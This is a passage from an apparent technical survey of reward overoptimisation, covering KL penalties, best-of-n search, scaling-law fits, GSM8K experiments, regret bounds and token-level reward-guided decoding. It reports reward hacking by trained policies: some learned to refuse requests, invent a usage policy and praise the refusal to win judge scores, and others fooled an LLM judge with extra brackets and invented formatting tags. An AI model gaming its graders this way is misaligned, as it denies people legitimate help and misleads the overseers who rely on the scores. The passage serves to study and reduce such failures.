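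When the checker accepted a different wrong answer for each problem, training reduced this share to 2.5%, because training on the other 63 problems pushed the model away from that answer. When it accepted the same wrong answer for every problem, the share ended at 16.0% on average. One collapsed run out of ten accounts for much of that increase, and the median was 11%. But with a learning rate three times as high, all ten runs amplified the error, by an average of 60 percentage points. When each problem had its own parameters, the result no longer depended on how many problems shared the error.

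Best-of-n would leave the share at 12.8% for any n if it breaks ties at random, because all accepted answers have the same score and tied responses keep their original relative frequencies. Li and colleagues point out that the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective has the same property. The errors spread or cancelled in their experiment because real training takes gradient steps on shared weights.

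Search requires extra computation for every query, since best-of-64 generates and scores 64 responses for each one it delivers. But a developer can choose n separately for each request, while changing β normally requires retraining. Methods that select during generation can be adjusted similarly through the search width, which is the number of partial responses they keep.

### The 2022 experiment

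In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) compared training with search, using the same reward models for both, and later researchers have reused their design. Measuring true quality at many points during optimization would have required a huge number of human judgements, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead.

The gold model scored pairs of responses to the same prompt and labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. This produced 100,000 synthetic comparisons, 10% of which the team reserved for validation. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters to predict these preferences. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm), and recorded how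 the gold score changed.

With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, and setting the reference model's average gold score to zero, they fitted these curves:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β differ between the methods, and this β is unrelated to the penalty coefficient.

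The square root makes sense for small changes to a policy because the average reward changes in proportion to the size of the shift, while the KL divergence grows with its square. The reward should therefore start out roughly proportional to d, with slope α for best-of-n. The second term in each formula describes the damage from overoptimisation, which grows faster than d.

For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that d, or four times the KL divergence. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gain would peak at 1 at 4 nats, or about 150 samples, and fall to zero at 16 nats, or roughly 24 million samples. For reinforcement learning, the logarithm makes the decline more gradual. The score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain disappears only at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues note that the reinforcement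 learning formula probably fails near the origin, where its slope is infinite.

They chose both formulas because they fitted the data, not because a theory predicted them. But the best-of-n formula, which they settled on using samples up to n = 1,000 (a KL divergence of about 6 nats), then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). These KL values come from the standard formula for best-of-n, which gives an upper bound on the true KL.

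Larger proxies were harder to exploit. As the proxy grew, β fell smoothly for both methods, while α for reinforcement learning hardly changed. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 preference comparisons were barely better than chance. The 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score, so it gained less from optimisation than the smaller one, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

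Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in gold score mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep giving longer answers higher scores well past the point where length helps. Random noise in the proxy can't explain the decline. If the proxy reward were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold reward, selecting for a high proxy score would select equally for quality and noise. The gold score would then rise half as much as the proxy score, but it would never fall.

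### Why reinforcement learning uses more KL

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, and it began to overoptimise at a higher divergence. The divergence grows roughly with log n in best-of-n, while in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

Much of that divergence may be unrelated to reward. Suppose each of the four responses in the example has ten equally likely wordings with equal scores. A policy could match the tilted distribution over A, B, C and D but always use one wording for each. That would add log 10 = 2.30 nats to the original 0.57, for a total of 2.87, without changing the reward. Best-of-100 also has a divergence of 2.87 nats in this example, but its true reward is 1.10, compared with 2.22 for the policy with fixed wordings.

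Gradient training does tend to narrow a model's wording in this way. For a policy with separate parameters for each prompt, Li and colleagues give a formula showing that when two responses have equal pass/fail rewards, the more common one gains on the other until every response passes. Best-of-n preserves the relative frequency of the two responses.

Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare how strongly different methods optimise. Some changes to a policy add divergence without affecting either reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a lot and add little divergence. Divergence is still useful within one method, where plotting results against it gave them smooth and predictable curves.

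When they plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between proxy and gold but eventually reached a higher gold score than best-of-n. So best-of-n's low divergence does not make it much less prone to reward hacking than reinforcement learning at the same proxy score.

### The penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in nearly all of these reinforcement learning runs, so their main comparison is between two methods that maximise only the proxy reward.

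A separate set of runs varied the KL penalty. A stronger penalty made training level off at a smaller divergence, but the gold score at any given divergence was the same as without it, so stopping an unpenalised run early would have given the same gold score. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores.

If this result were general, the penalty coefficient, the number of training steps and n would all serve the same purpose, and search would lose little by having only n to adjust. But Gao and colleagues caution that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training. PPO also discourages each update from moving far from a recent version of the policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the KL penalty as similar in spirit to this constraint.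 The runs without a KL penalty were therefore still somewhat restrained.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the same design in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, and their results partly agree. Their gold judge was an open model with 120 billion parameters, and they trained smaller models to imitate its scores. Policies trained against judges that gave a score without reasoning first showed the 2022 pattern, in which the training reward rose and the gold score eventually fell. Adding a KL penalty did not improve performance, so they left it out by default.

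Policies trained with judges that reasoned before scoring got very high scores from both those judges and the gold judge. The policies had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and then praise the refusal as appropriate. A gold model is only a stand-in for human judgement, so a rising gold score can itself be a sign of reward hacking.

The best evidence that the penalty does more than stop training early comes from *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained Qwen models with no penalty, a KL penalty, or gradient regularisation, which favours solutions where small changes to the weights barely affect the reward. The first three rows below show win rates against reference answers, and the others show accuracy on GSM8K,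 a set of school mathematics problems.

| Source of reward | Parameters | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Learned reward model | 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Learned reward model | 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Rule that checks the answer | 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
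| Rule that checks the answer | 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Language model as judge | 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language model as judge | 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The runs with a learned reward model all used early stopping, and the KL penalty still improved the win rate by 4 to 9 points. This is hard to reconcile with the 2022 result, although the models, algorithm and tasks were different. The penalty made the biggest difference when a language model judged the larger model. Without the penalty, accuracy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9%. In similar runs with the smaller model, the policy learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. When a rule checked the final answer instead, the penalty made the smaller model worse and hardly affected the larger one.

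Gradient regularisation did better than the KL penalty in every row, even though it does not keep the policy near the reference model. Ackermann and colleagues also kept the KL penalty but periodically replaced the reference model with the current policy. On a summarisation task scored by a gold model, this raised a one-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed penalty, however weak, did as well. Staying near the original model reduces reward hacking, but these results suggest there are better ways to reduce it.

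### Heavy-tailed reward errors

In theory, a KL penalty can also fail completely. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves this for heavy-tailed rewards, where the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the chance that a response from the reference model has a proxy reward above t is 1/t³. Rewards above 10,000 then occur once in a trillion responses. A policy that produces such responses 0.1% of the time and otherwise copies the reference model raises the average proxy reward by at least 10, with a KL divergence of about 0.02 nats. With a threshold of a million and a frequency of 0.001%, the gain is still at least 10, but the divergence falls to 0.0003 nats.

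If the high scores are errors, the policy is no better than the reference model. No positive penalty coefficient prevents this, because the penalty becomes negligible.

Here best-of-n has a protection that the KL penalty lacks. It can raise a response's probability by at most a factor of n, so it would need at least a billion samples to return a one-in-a-trillion response 0.1% of the time. Heavy-tailed reward errors can still affect it, though. *Catastrophic Goodhart* also considers keeping only responses with a proxy reward above some threshold, which is close to what best-of-n does at large n. If the errors are heavy-tailed and independent of quality, under some further conditions the average quality of the remaining responses returns to that of the reference model as the threshold rises.

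The theory is more encouraging when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. If quality also has no upper limit, the true reward of the optimal policy grows without bound as the penalty weakens. But this result requires independence. Suppose quality is normally distributed and the proxy is accurate for very good and very bad responses but noisy for ordinary ones. The highest proxy scores then come almost entirely from ordinary responses with large errors, even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality.

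To see which case applies in practice, the researchers examined two open reward models. One gave 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model scores that looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed. Its scores for random strings of tokens were less clear. Heavy tails therefore probably did not cause the decline that Gao and colleagues observed, and the researchers suggest that it happened because errors and quality are dependent. They also point out that training may never find a policy with almost no divergence and a huge proxy reward, even if one exists. A bounded reward function would prevent the problem, but it would distort tasks such as trading, where rare large gains and losses matter.

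### Training recipes without a penalty

Many developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL term since 2025. Ackermann and colleagues list GLM-4.5 and Olmo among the projects that dropped it, while Kimi's developers kept it for stability. DAPO's developers dropped it to let the model move further from the reference model. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a project on science and mathematics reasoning, removed the penalty because the policy and the reference model would not both fit in the memory of two GPUs.

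These recipes mostly use rules to check answers, and in that setting the penalty often does more harm than good. Shah and colleagues found that larger penalties lowered performance on mathematics. But when they trained models asynchronously, on responses generated by a version of the policy several updates old, some runs became unstable without a KL term, and adding a well-implemented one stabilised them.

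*APO* (2025) found a similar trade-off over time in models that read both images and text. The model trained without the KL penalty learned faster and scored higher on a mathematical reasoning test for most of training, but its performance then began to decline. The model trained with the penalty kept improving and did better on general benchmarks throughout.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps the KL penalty but corrects the biased gradient in GRPO's version and adjusts the penalty's strength by domain. It reports that mathematics can benefit from a weak penalty or none. This is consistent with the results of Ackermann and colleagues, since the penalty is most useful where the reward is easiest to exploit.

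### Forgetting without a penalty

The other common argument for the penalty is that it protects abilities unrelated to the task. Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that divergence predicts forgetting seems to support this, but they ran reinforcement learning without an explicit KL term. The resulting models still forgot much less than models that reached the same performance on the new task through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers.

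Shenfeld and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised training because it trains on the model's own outputs. Each update only reweights responses the model already gives, while supervised training can pull it towards answers it would never have written. In their toy image problem, they also calculated which fully correct set of labels was closest to the original model. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

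Their best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence from the original model to the trained one, the reverse of the direction that the usual penalty restricts. In the toy problem, the two directions predicted forgetting about equally well, with an R² of 0.96 for theirs and 0.93 for the usual one. But the two measures can differ widely. If the trained model stops giving a response that the original model gave, their measure is infinite, while the usual penalty barely changes if that response was rare.

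Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained Llama and Qwen models of up to eight billion parameters with a KL penalty (β = 0.05) and without one. The balance between learning the new task and forgetting old ones was similar in both cases, except for Llama models on an instruction-following task. They also credit training on the model's own outputs with reducing forgetting, and found that supervised training caused substantially less forgetting when the current model generated fresh training data at the start of each epoch (one pass through the prompts).

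Shenfeld and colleagues also prove a result that connects training with search. If the reward is pass or fail, sampling from the reference model until a response passes gives the smallest KL divergence from that model of any policy that always passes. Best-of-n approaches this distribution as n grows. Under idealised assumptions, unpenalised reinforcement learning converges to the closest always-passing policy that the network can represent. With a perfect checker, both methods therefore stay as close to the reference model as they can while always answering correctly, even without a KL penalty. If the checker makes mistakes, best-of-n converges to the mix of right and wrong answers found among the reference model's accepted responses.

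## Best-of-n on school mathematics: accuracy rises, then falls

Gao and colleagues measured true quality with a second reward model, which may also have faults. GSM8K avoids this problem because each of its school mathematics questions has one correct final answer. Software can check every response, so accuracy can serve as the true reward. Two groups have run best-of-n on these questions with learned reward models that had no access to the answer key. With a weak reward model, accuracy typically rose at small n and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising.

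### Two experiments on GSM8K

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) sampled about 20,000 responses per test question from several small language models. To simulate best-of-n, they drew 50 random subsets of n responses from each pool and recorded how often the top-scoring response was correct. The smallest of their four reward models was OASST, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the OpenAssistant project.

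With OASST, accuracy first rose above the reference model's and then fell. The table shows the relative change in accuracy from a single draw to n = 8,192.

| Reference model | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.61% | +4.10% | +12.12% | +13.12% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.06% | +1.19% | +5.71% | +5.87% |
| Mistral-7B | −12.10% | +22.46% | +58.31% | +63.69% |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.35% | +11.45% | +27.43% | +30.49% |

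With 8,192 candidates, best-of-n returns a response very close to the one the reward model scores highest. The negative figures therefore mean that the responses OASST scored highest were correct less often than responses drawn at random. The other reward models still improved accuracy at this n, although a smaller n might have improved it more.

Schweisthal and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with newer language models. They stored 512 responses to each of the 1,319 test questions and compared OASST with Skywork, a more recent reward model. They report accuracy as the change in percentage points from n = 1.

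| Reference model | OASST, best n | OASST, n = 256 | Skywork, n = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | at least +4.84 | +4.23 | +23.71 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | at least +0.33 | −0.51 | +15.92 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0 (at n = 1) | −1.50 | +3.11 |

With OASST, accuracy peaked between n = 2 and n = 128 for Gemma and Llama. By n = 256, Gemma had lost at least 0.6 points from its peak but was still well above its starting accuracy. Llama had lost at least 0.8 points and was slightly below its accuracy at n = 1. No n above 1 improved Qwen's accuracy. For all three models, the average OASST score of the selected responses rose with n, so the score did not show when accuracy stopped improving.

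These losses are small compared with the gains from a better reward model. Skywork has 1.7 billion parameters, only slightly more than OASST, so size probably isn't the main reason for the difference. The reference model matters too, since OASST helped Gemma and hurt Qwen. A stronger reference model may make fewer of the crude mistakes that a weak reward model can detect.

### The same curve with four responses

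The four-response example produces the same pattern, and its average true reward under best-of-n has a simple formula:

3 × 0.99^n − 0.8^n − 0.5^n

| n | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.71 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 2.57 | 2.41 |
| 10 | 2.99 | 2.60 |
| 16 | 3.12 | 2.53 |
| 64 | 3.47 | 1.58 |
| 100 | 3.63 | 1.10 |

Going from n candidates to n + 1 changes the true reward by

0.2 × 0.8^n + 0.5 × 0.5^n − 0.03 × 0.99^n

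The positive terms reflect the falling chance of returning A or B, and the negative term reflects the rising chance of returning D. Each extra candidate shrinks the positive terms by a fifth or more, but the negative term by only 1%. At n = 10, best-of-n returns D 9.6% of the time. Beyond that, the negative term outweighs the positive ones, so each extra candidate lowers accuracy. From n = 59 onwards, best-of-n is less accurate than a single draw.

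### A bound with two parts

Huang and colleagues explain the rise and fall with a bound on regret, which is the gap in expected true reward between a good comparison policy π* and best-of-n. The bound depends on how well the reference model covers the responses that π* would give, and on how accurate the reward model is:

C = E_π*[ π*(y) / π_ref(y) ]

ε² = E_π_ref[ (proxy reward − true reward)² ]

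A large coefficient C means poor coverage. In the example, a policy that always returns response C, the best response, has a coefficient of 1/0.19 = 5.3, and one that always returns response D has a coefficient of 100. The squared error ε² is 0.01 × 4² = 0.16, because the proxy is wrong only about response D.

If rewards run from 0 to R and n is larger than about C log(R/ε²), then, up to a constant factor,

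regret ≤ R × C × log(R/ε²) / n + √(n × ε²)

The part that shrinks with n is the reward lost by failing to draw a good enough response. With n draws, best-of-n can compete with π* on responses that π* makes up to about n times as likely as the reference model does, ignoring a logarithmic factor. By Markov's inequality, responses with higher ratios make up at most about C/n of π*'s output, and missing one reduces the reward by at most R.

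The part that grows with n is the loss from relying on the proxy, and it follows from the cap of n on the density ratio. The proxy's average error on the responses that best-of-n returns is the average of (density ratio × error) over the reference model's responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the square root of (average squared ratio × ε²). The density ratio averages 1 and never exceeds n, so its average square is at most n.

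This upper bound is closest to the actual average error when the errors are concentrated in responses with a probability of about 1/n. In the example, the bound is 4 at n = 100, and the actual average error is 2.54. At n = 4, when D rarely appears among the candidates, the bound is 0.8 and the actual average error is 0.16.

### Why one number cannot do both jobs

Best-of-n has only one setting, n. Raising it uses more computation and improves the chance of drawing a good response, but also loosens the only limit on drift from the reference model. Huang and colleagues show the resulting loss in performance by comparing best-of-n with the best that any method could achieve.

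If we ignore R, constants and logarithms, the two parts of the bound are equal at n = (C/ε)^(2/3), and the regret is then proportional to ε^(2/3). By contrast, the limit that applies to every method, however much computation it uses, is proportional to ε. That limit is ¼ × √(C × ε²).

Suppose C is close to 1 and ε is 0.01. The best n is about 22, where each part of the bound is about 0.05, while an ideal method would have a regret of around 0.01. Huang and colleagues also prove that any method restricted to n samples can have a regret of about 1/n, so reaching 0.01 takes around 100 samples. But if best-of-n uses 100 samples, the part of its bound due to reward errors grows to 0.1.

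The upper bound alone might be too pessimistic, so the researchers also prove lower bounds for best-of-n. For any sufficiently large n, they construct a problem with good coverage in which the regret is about √(n × ε²), up to logarithmic factors. The reward errors in this problem affect responses that the reference model rarely writes and that start to appear among the candidates when n is large. For every n, there is also a problem in which the regret is at least about ε^(2/3). That problem may differ for each n, so a particular problem may still have a good n, but knowing C and ε isn't enough to choose an n with a better guarantee. InferenceTimePessimism, the researchers' alternative, avoids the conflict by using separate parameters for computation and regularisation.

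Best-of-n does better when no response is much more likely under π* than under the reference model. If the largest ratio of these two probabilities is K, the part of the regret bound that shrinks with n falls as exp(−n/K) instead of 1/n. With n of about K log(R/ε), the regret is proportional to ε, apart from a logarithmic factor.

School mathematics fits this case. Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly with probability p, and let π* be the same model restricted to correct responses. Every correct response is then 1/p times as likely under π* as under the reference model, so K = C = 1/p. The chance that all n candidates are wrong is (1 − p)^n, which also falls exponentially. This may be why Huang and colleagues found that best-of-n with a well-chosen n did about as well as their own method on these tasks. They expect a larger gap when the reward also depends on the quality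 of the reasoning, but they did not test this.

### Does the curve have only one peak?

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes the decline as a winner's curse. The highest-scoring response is often one that the reward model overrates, just as the highest bidder in an auction is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

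According to a theorem in the paper, the true reward either always moves in one direction as n grows or turns exactly once. The turn can be a peak, called the hacking threshold, or a trough, where the true reward falls and then recovers. In the theorem, each proxy score is replaced with its percentile among the reference model's responses, so that scores are uniform between 0 and 1.

The theorem is meant to cover any bounded, non-negative true reward, but it fails for some of them. Suppose D's probability in the example is 0.0099 instead of 0.01, and the remaining 0.0001 belongs to a fifth response, E, with a proxy reward of 5 and a true reward of 3. The average true reward is 2.61 at n = 10 and 0.17 at n = 500. It then rises to 1.90 at n = 10,000 and 3.00 at n = 100,000, so the curve has both a peak and a trough.

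A version of Descartes' rule of signs implies that the curve can turn at most as many times as the true reward changes direction when the responses are listed in order of proxy reward. In the original example, the true rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 0, which change direction once, so there is only one peak. With E added, they change direction twice. It is therefore reasonable to expect a single peak if the reward model is informative about ordinary responses and unreliable only at the top of its range.

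Khalaf and colleagues use the single-peak result in HedgeTune, an algorithm that takes the proxy and true rewards of a sample of responses and looks for the best n, where the slope of the true-reward curve is zero. For best-of-n, this slope is the covariance, across winning responses, between the true reward and the logarithm of the winner's percentile. When n is below the peak, winners with higher proxy scores tend to have higher true rewards, and when n is above it, they tend to have lower ones. HedgeTune can also keep n fixed and tune a softened best-of-n, which picks a candidate at random, favoring higher scores. If the curve may turn more than once, checking the true reward at a range of values of n is safer than stopping at the first point where the slope is zero.

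### Win rate or expected reward

Sriraman and Block dispute that best-of-n is suboptimal. They argue that the conclusion depends on measuring performance by expected true reward and the reward model's quality by squared error. Developers usually train reward models on comparisons between pairs of responses, and often evaluate language models the same way. Such comparisons may not imply a true reward with meaningful units.

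Squared error also depends on the size of the scores, while best-of-n depends only on their order. For example, raising D's proxy reward from 4 to 8 quadruples the squared error to 0.64 without affecting best-of-n.

Sriraman and Block therefore use win rate against the reference model and the pairwise error, ε_pw, which is the share of response pairs that the reward model misranks. A reversed pair counts as 1, and a pair tied under only one of the two rewards counts as ½. In the example, the proxy misranks a pair only when exactly one response is D, so ε_pw is 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0198, whatever D's exact score.

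Their bound on win-rate regret, up to a constant factor, is

n × ε_pw × log(1/ε_pw) + E_M, with M = n / log(1/ε_pw)

Here E_M is the amount by which π*(y)/π_ref(y) exceeds M, or zero if it doesn't, averaged over the reference model's responses. It shrinks as n grows, because more samples let best-of-n match a comparison policy that is further from the reference model. The other part grows because the cap on the density ratio rises with n.

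They also prove that, for any method that only samples and scores, there are rewards and a comparison policy for which the regret is at least about the smallest value of M × ε_pw + E_M. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n matches this lower bound up to a logarithmic factor. The proof assumes that no single response has positive probability, which is only an approximation for language models.

The two sets of results are compatible because their worst cases differ. The lower bounds of Huang and colleagues rely on rare responses with large differences in reward, which greatly affect an average but hardly affect a win rate, where each comparison counts for at most 1.

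The two measures of error can also differ widely. If many responses are almost equally good, a little noise in the scores can misrank a large share of pairs while the squared error stays tiny. Conversely, Sriraman and Block prove that a small pairwise error does not limit the loss of expected reward. Their construction gives the same top score to a group of responses, a few of which are worthless. Few pairs are misranked, but increasing the value of the good responses can make the loss from choosing a worthless one arbitrarily large.

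A large n is still dangerous if we use win rate instead of expected reward. In the example, the true win rate against the reference model rises from 0.50 at n = 1 to 0.79 at n = 9, then falls to 0.33 at n = 100. It peaks at almost the same n as expected reward.

If D's true reward is −100 instead of 0, the win rate and the expected true reward peak at different values of n. The win rates don't change, because D was already the worst response, so the win rate is still highest at n = 9. But the expected true reward is now 0.67 at n = 1 and −6.04 at n = 9, so the best choice is not to search.

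Expected reward is the better measure when some mistakes do far more harm than others, as in medical advice or code that runs on live systems. Win rate suits tasks such as creative writing better, because people can say which of two responses they prefer but not by how much. Win rate also depends on which model the responses are compared against. If that is a stronger model instead of the reference model, the error part of the bound is multiplied by the largest density ratio between the stronger model and the reference model, which can be very large for long responses.

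On GSM8K, win rate and accuracy have the same best n. Every response is either right or wrong, so the win rate is ½ plus half the gain in accuracy over the reference model. Both analyses predict that best-of-n can do nearly as well as any method on such tasks if n is well chosen, and that too large an n can do harm.

### Choosing n from logged data

A developer can't use the bounds to choose n, because C, ε and the constants are unknown. The proxy reward doesn't help either, since it rises with n whether or not the responses improve. Finding the peak requires some true rewards. HedgeTune needs a true reward for every sampled response, which takes little work with an answer key but a lot when people have to judge the responses.

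The log-based estimator of Schweisthal and colleagues needs only one per prompt. The simplest way to use it is to choose the candidate n with the highest estimate. But the highest of several noisy estimates is likely to be an overestimate, so this rule is also subject to the winner's curse.

The more cautious rule, Safe Improvement, calculates a lower confidence bound on each candidate n's gain over n = 1. It widens the margins because it compares several candidates on the same data. It then selects the n with the highest lower bound, or n = 1 if no bound is above zero. As the number of logged prompts grows, the chance of choosing an n that is worse than the reference model falls to at most a preset level, which was 5% in the experiments.

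Both rules easily handled a synthetic test in which the true reward peaked at an intermediate n. The test had 16 ordinary responses and 8 rare, poor ones with inflated scores. The best n was 8, which improved the true reward by 0.071, while n = 256 lowered it by 0.388. Both rules gained at least 0.067 on average and never chose a harmful n.

GSM8K was harder. The researchers revealed one true reward for each of 3,973 questions, chose an n between 1 and 256, and measured the resulting accuracy on the separate test questions. They repeated this 100 times. In the table, gains are in percentage points, and the harm rate is the share of repetitions in which the chosen n gave lower accuracy than n = 1.

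| Reward model | Reference model | Highest estimate: gain | Harm rate | Safe Improvement: gain | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | Gemma-2-2B | +4.51 | 0% | +3.98 | 0% |
| OASST | Llama-3.2-3B | −0.09 | 53% | −0.05 | 12% |
| OASST | Qwen3.5-4B | −0.82 | 73% | −0.19 | 14% |
| Skywork | Gemma-2-2B | +22.91 | 0% | +20.57 | 0% |
| Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | +15.07 | 0% | +14.12 | 0% |
| Skywork | Qwen3.5-4B | +2.91 | 0% | +2.23 | 0% |

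Safe Improvement prevented most of the harmful choices but gave up some accuracy where a large n was useful. Its harm rates of 12% and 14% were well above the intended 5% because the logs contain little information about large values of n. Best-of-256 mostly returns responses that the reference model rarely writes, so only a few logged responses carry much weight in the estimate. At n = 256, the 3,973 logged rewards provided only about as much information as 25 equally weighted ones, and the confidence intervals were too narrow.

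Adding n = 512 to the list of candidates roughly doubled the harm rates, to 24% for Llama and 33% for Qwen. A simpler estimator, which uses the density ratios without a model of the rewards, had wider intervals and reduced the harm rates with OASST to 0% and 1%. But it was so conservative that it gained only 0.38 of the 3.11 points available for Qwen with Skywork.

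## Choosing each token by reward

Best-of-n uses the reward model only after the responses are finished. *ARGS* (Alignment as Reward-Guided Search; Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) instead generates a single response and uses the reward model to help choose each token.

### The scoring rule

At each step, the software takes the k tokens with the highest probability under the reference model. It appends each of them in turn to the text so far, gets a reward for the result, and computes

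score(v) = LM(v | text so far) + w × r(text so far, then v)

Here LM is the reference model's score for token v, and w is the weight on the reward. The greedy version picks the token with the highest score. The stochastic version picks each token with probability proportional to exp(score/τ), and a higher temperature τ makes the choice more random. With w = 0, the greedy version is ordinary greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token.

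Descriptions of ARGS differ on what LM is. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026), which uses ARGS as a baseline, describes it as adding the reward to the raw logits, the numbers that a model converts into probabilities. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) writes the formula with log-probabilities. Both versions lead to the same choices, because at any given step the logit and log-probability differ by the same amount for every token.

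Khanov and colleagues ran their main experiment on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people chose the more helpful and harmless of two replies. They used a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model that they had fine-tuned on the preferred replies, with w = 1.5, k = 10 and at most 128 new tokens. The greedy version of ARGS raised the average reward to 6.87, from 5.73 with greedy decoding. They reported this as a gain of 19.56%, but the percentage means little because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. The same reward model guided and scored the responses, so this was a gain in proxy reward.

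In a separate check on 300 prompts, GPT-4 rated ARGS as better than or equal to greedy decoding 64.33% of the time and ordinary top-k sampling 54.33% of the time. These figures count ties as successes, so two equally good methods would score above 50% if there were any ties.

### The likeliest response and a random one

ARGS differs from best-of-n in that the reference model is part of the score. To see what this achieves, suppose we score whole responses instead of tokens, using log-probabilities and w = 1/β. The score is then

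log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β = log π_tilt(y) + log Z

Since log Z is the same for every response, the highest-scoring response is the mode of the tilted distribution, its most probable response. The optimum of the KL-penalised objective is the whole distribution, so sampling from it gives different responses on different runs, whereas the mode is always the same response.

If we treat each of the four responses in the example as a single token, the greedy rule returns A when w is below 0.48, because A is the most likely response. It returns C when w is between 0.48 and log(0.19/0.01) = 2.94, D when w is higher, and never B.

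| w = 1/β | Greedy choice | KL (nats) | True reward | Tilted distribution: KL | Tilted distribution: true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 0.69 | 1 | 0 | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | C | 1.66 | 3 | 0.09 | 1.95 |
| 1.25 | C | 1.66 | 3 | 0.57 | 2.22 |
| 2.5 | C | 1.66 | 3 | 1.74 | 1.83 |
| 5 | D | 4.61 | 0 | 3.90 | 0.34 |

The tilted distribution changes gradually with w. At w = 2.94, it gives C and D a probability of 0.48 each. At that weight, the greedy rule switches from always returning the best response to always returning the worst. The greedy rule does better than the tilted distribution over a wide range of weights, but a developer who raises w gets no warning before the switch.

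A deterministic rule puts all its probability on one response y, so its KL divergence from the reference model is −log π_ref(y). This is 1.66 nats for C and 4.61 for D. The penalised objective for always returning y is r(y) + β log π_ref(y), which is β times the score above, so the rule finds the best policy among those that always give the same response. In the example at β = 0.8, that policy is to return C every time, which still scores slightly below the unmodified reference model.

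For long responses, a deterministic rule has a large KL divergence from the reference model even when it uses no reward. If greedy decoding picks 128 tokens with a typical probability of 0.5, its divergence is 128 × log 2, or 89 nats, while best-of-1,000 can't exceed 5.91 nats. The divergence of greedy decoding comes from the loss of variety, not from exploiting the reward model.

With τ = 1 and k large enough to include all four responses, the stochastic version would sample from the tilted distribution in this one-token example. Khanov and colleagues set τ to 0.7, which sharpens the distribution. At w = 1.25, this would raise C's probability from 0.54 to 0.66 and lower D's from 0.10 to 0.06. In their experiment, the stochastic version had a slightly lower average reward than the greedy one (6.56 against 6.87) but produced less repetitive text.

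### What changes when the response has many tokens

To sample a long response from the tilted distribution one token at a time, the software would have to choose each token v with probability proportional to

π_ref(v | text so far) × E[ exp(r(y)/β) ]

where the average is over all the ways the reference model might finish the response after v. The right reward for a fragment is therefore β times the logarithm of this average, which depends on how good the finished response is likely to be. Computing it exactly is impractical because, as Rashid and colleagues point out, the number of possible continuations grows exponentially with their length. ARGS uses the reward model's score for the fragment instead.

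A two-token version of the example shows how much can go wrong. Suppose A and D both begin with the token u, while B and C begin with v. The reference model writes u 51% of the time and v 49% of the time. At β = 0.8, the correct rewards for these one-token fragments are 1.48 for u and 2.54 for v, so the greedy rule picks v and then completes C.

Now suppose the reward model gives both fragments the same score. The rule picks u because u is slightly more likely, so it can no longer return C. It then completes A if w is below 1.30 and D if w is higher. The weight at which the rule starts returning D has fallen from 2.94 to 1.30, even though the reward model's scores for the four finished responses haven't changed.

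Even with the right fragment rewards, the greedy rule would not always find the most likely response under the tilted distribution. At each step it would pick the most likely next token under that distribution, and that token may lead to many fairly good responses rather than the most likely one. Sampling each token with the same rewards would reproduce the tilted distribution exactly.

### Why reward models misjudge fragments

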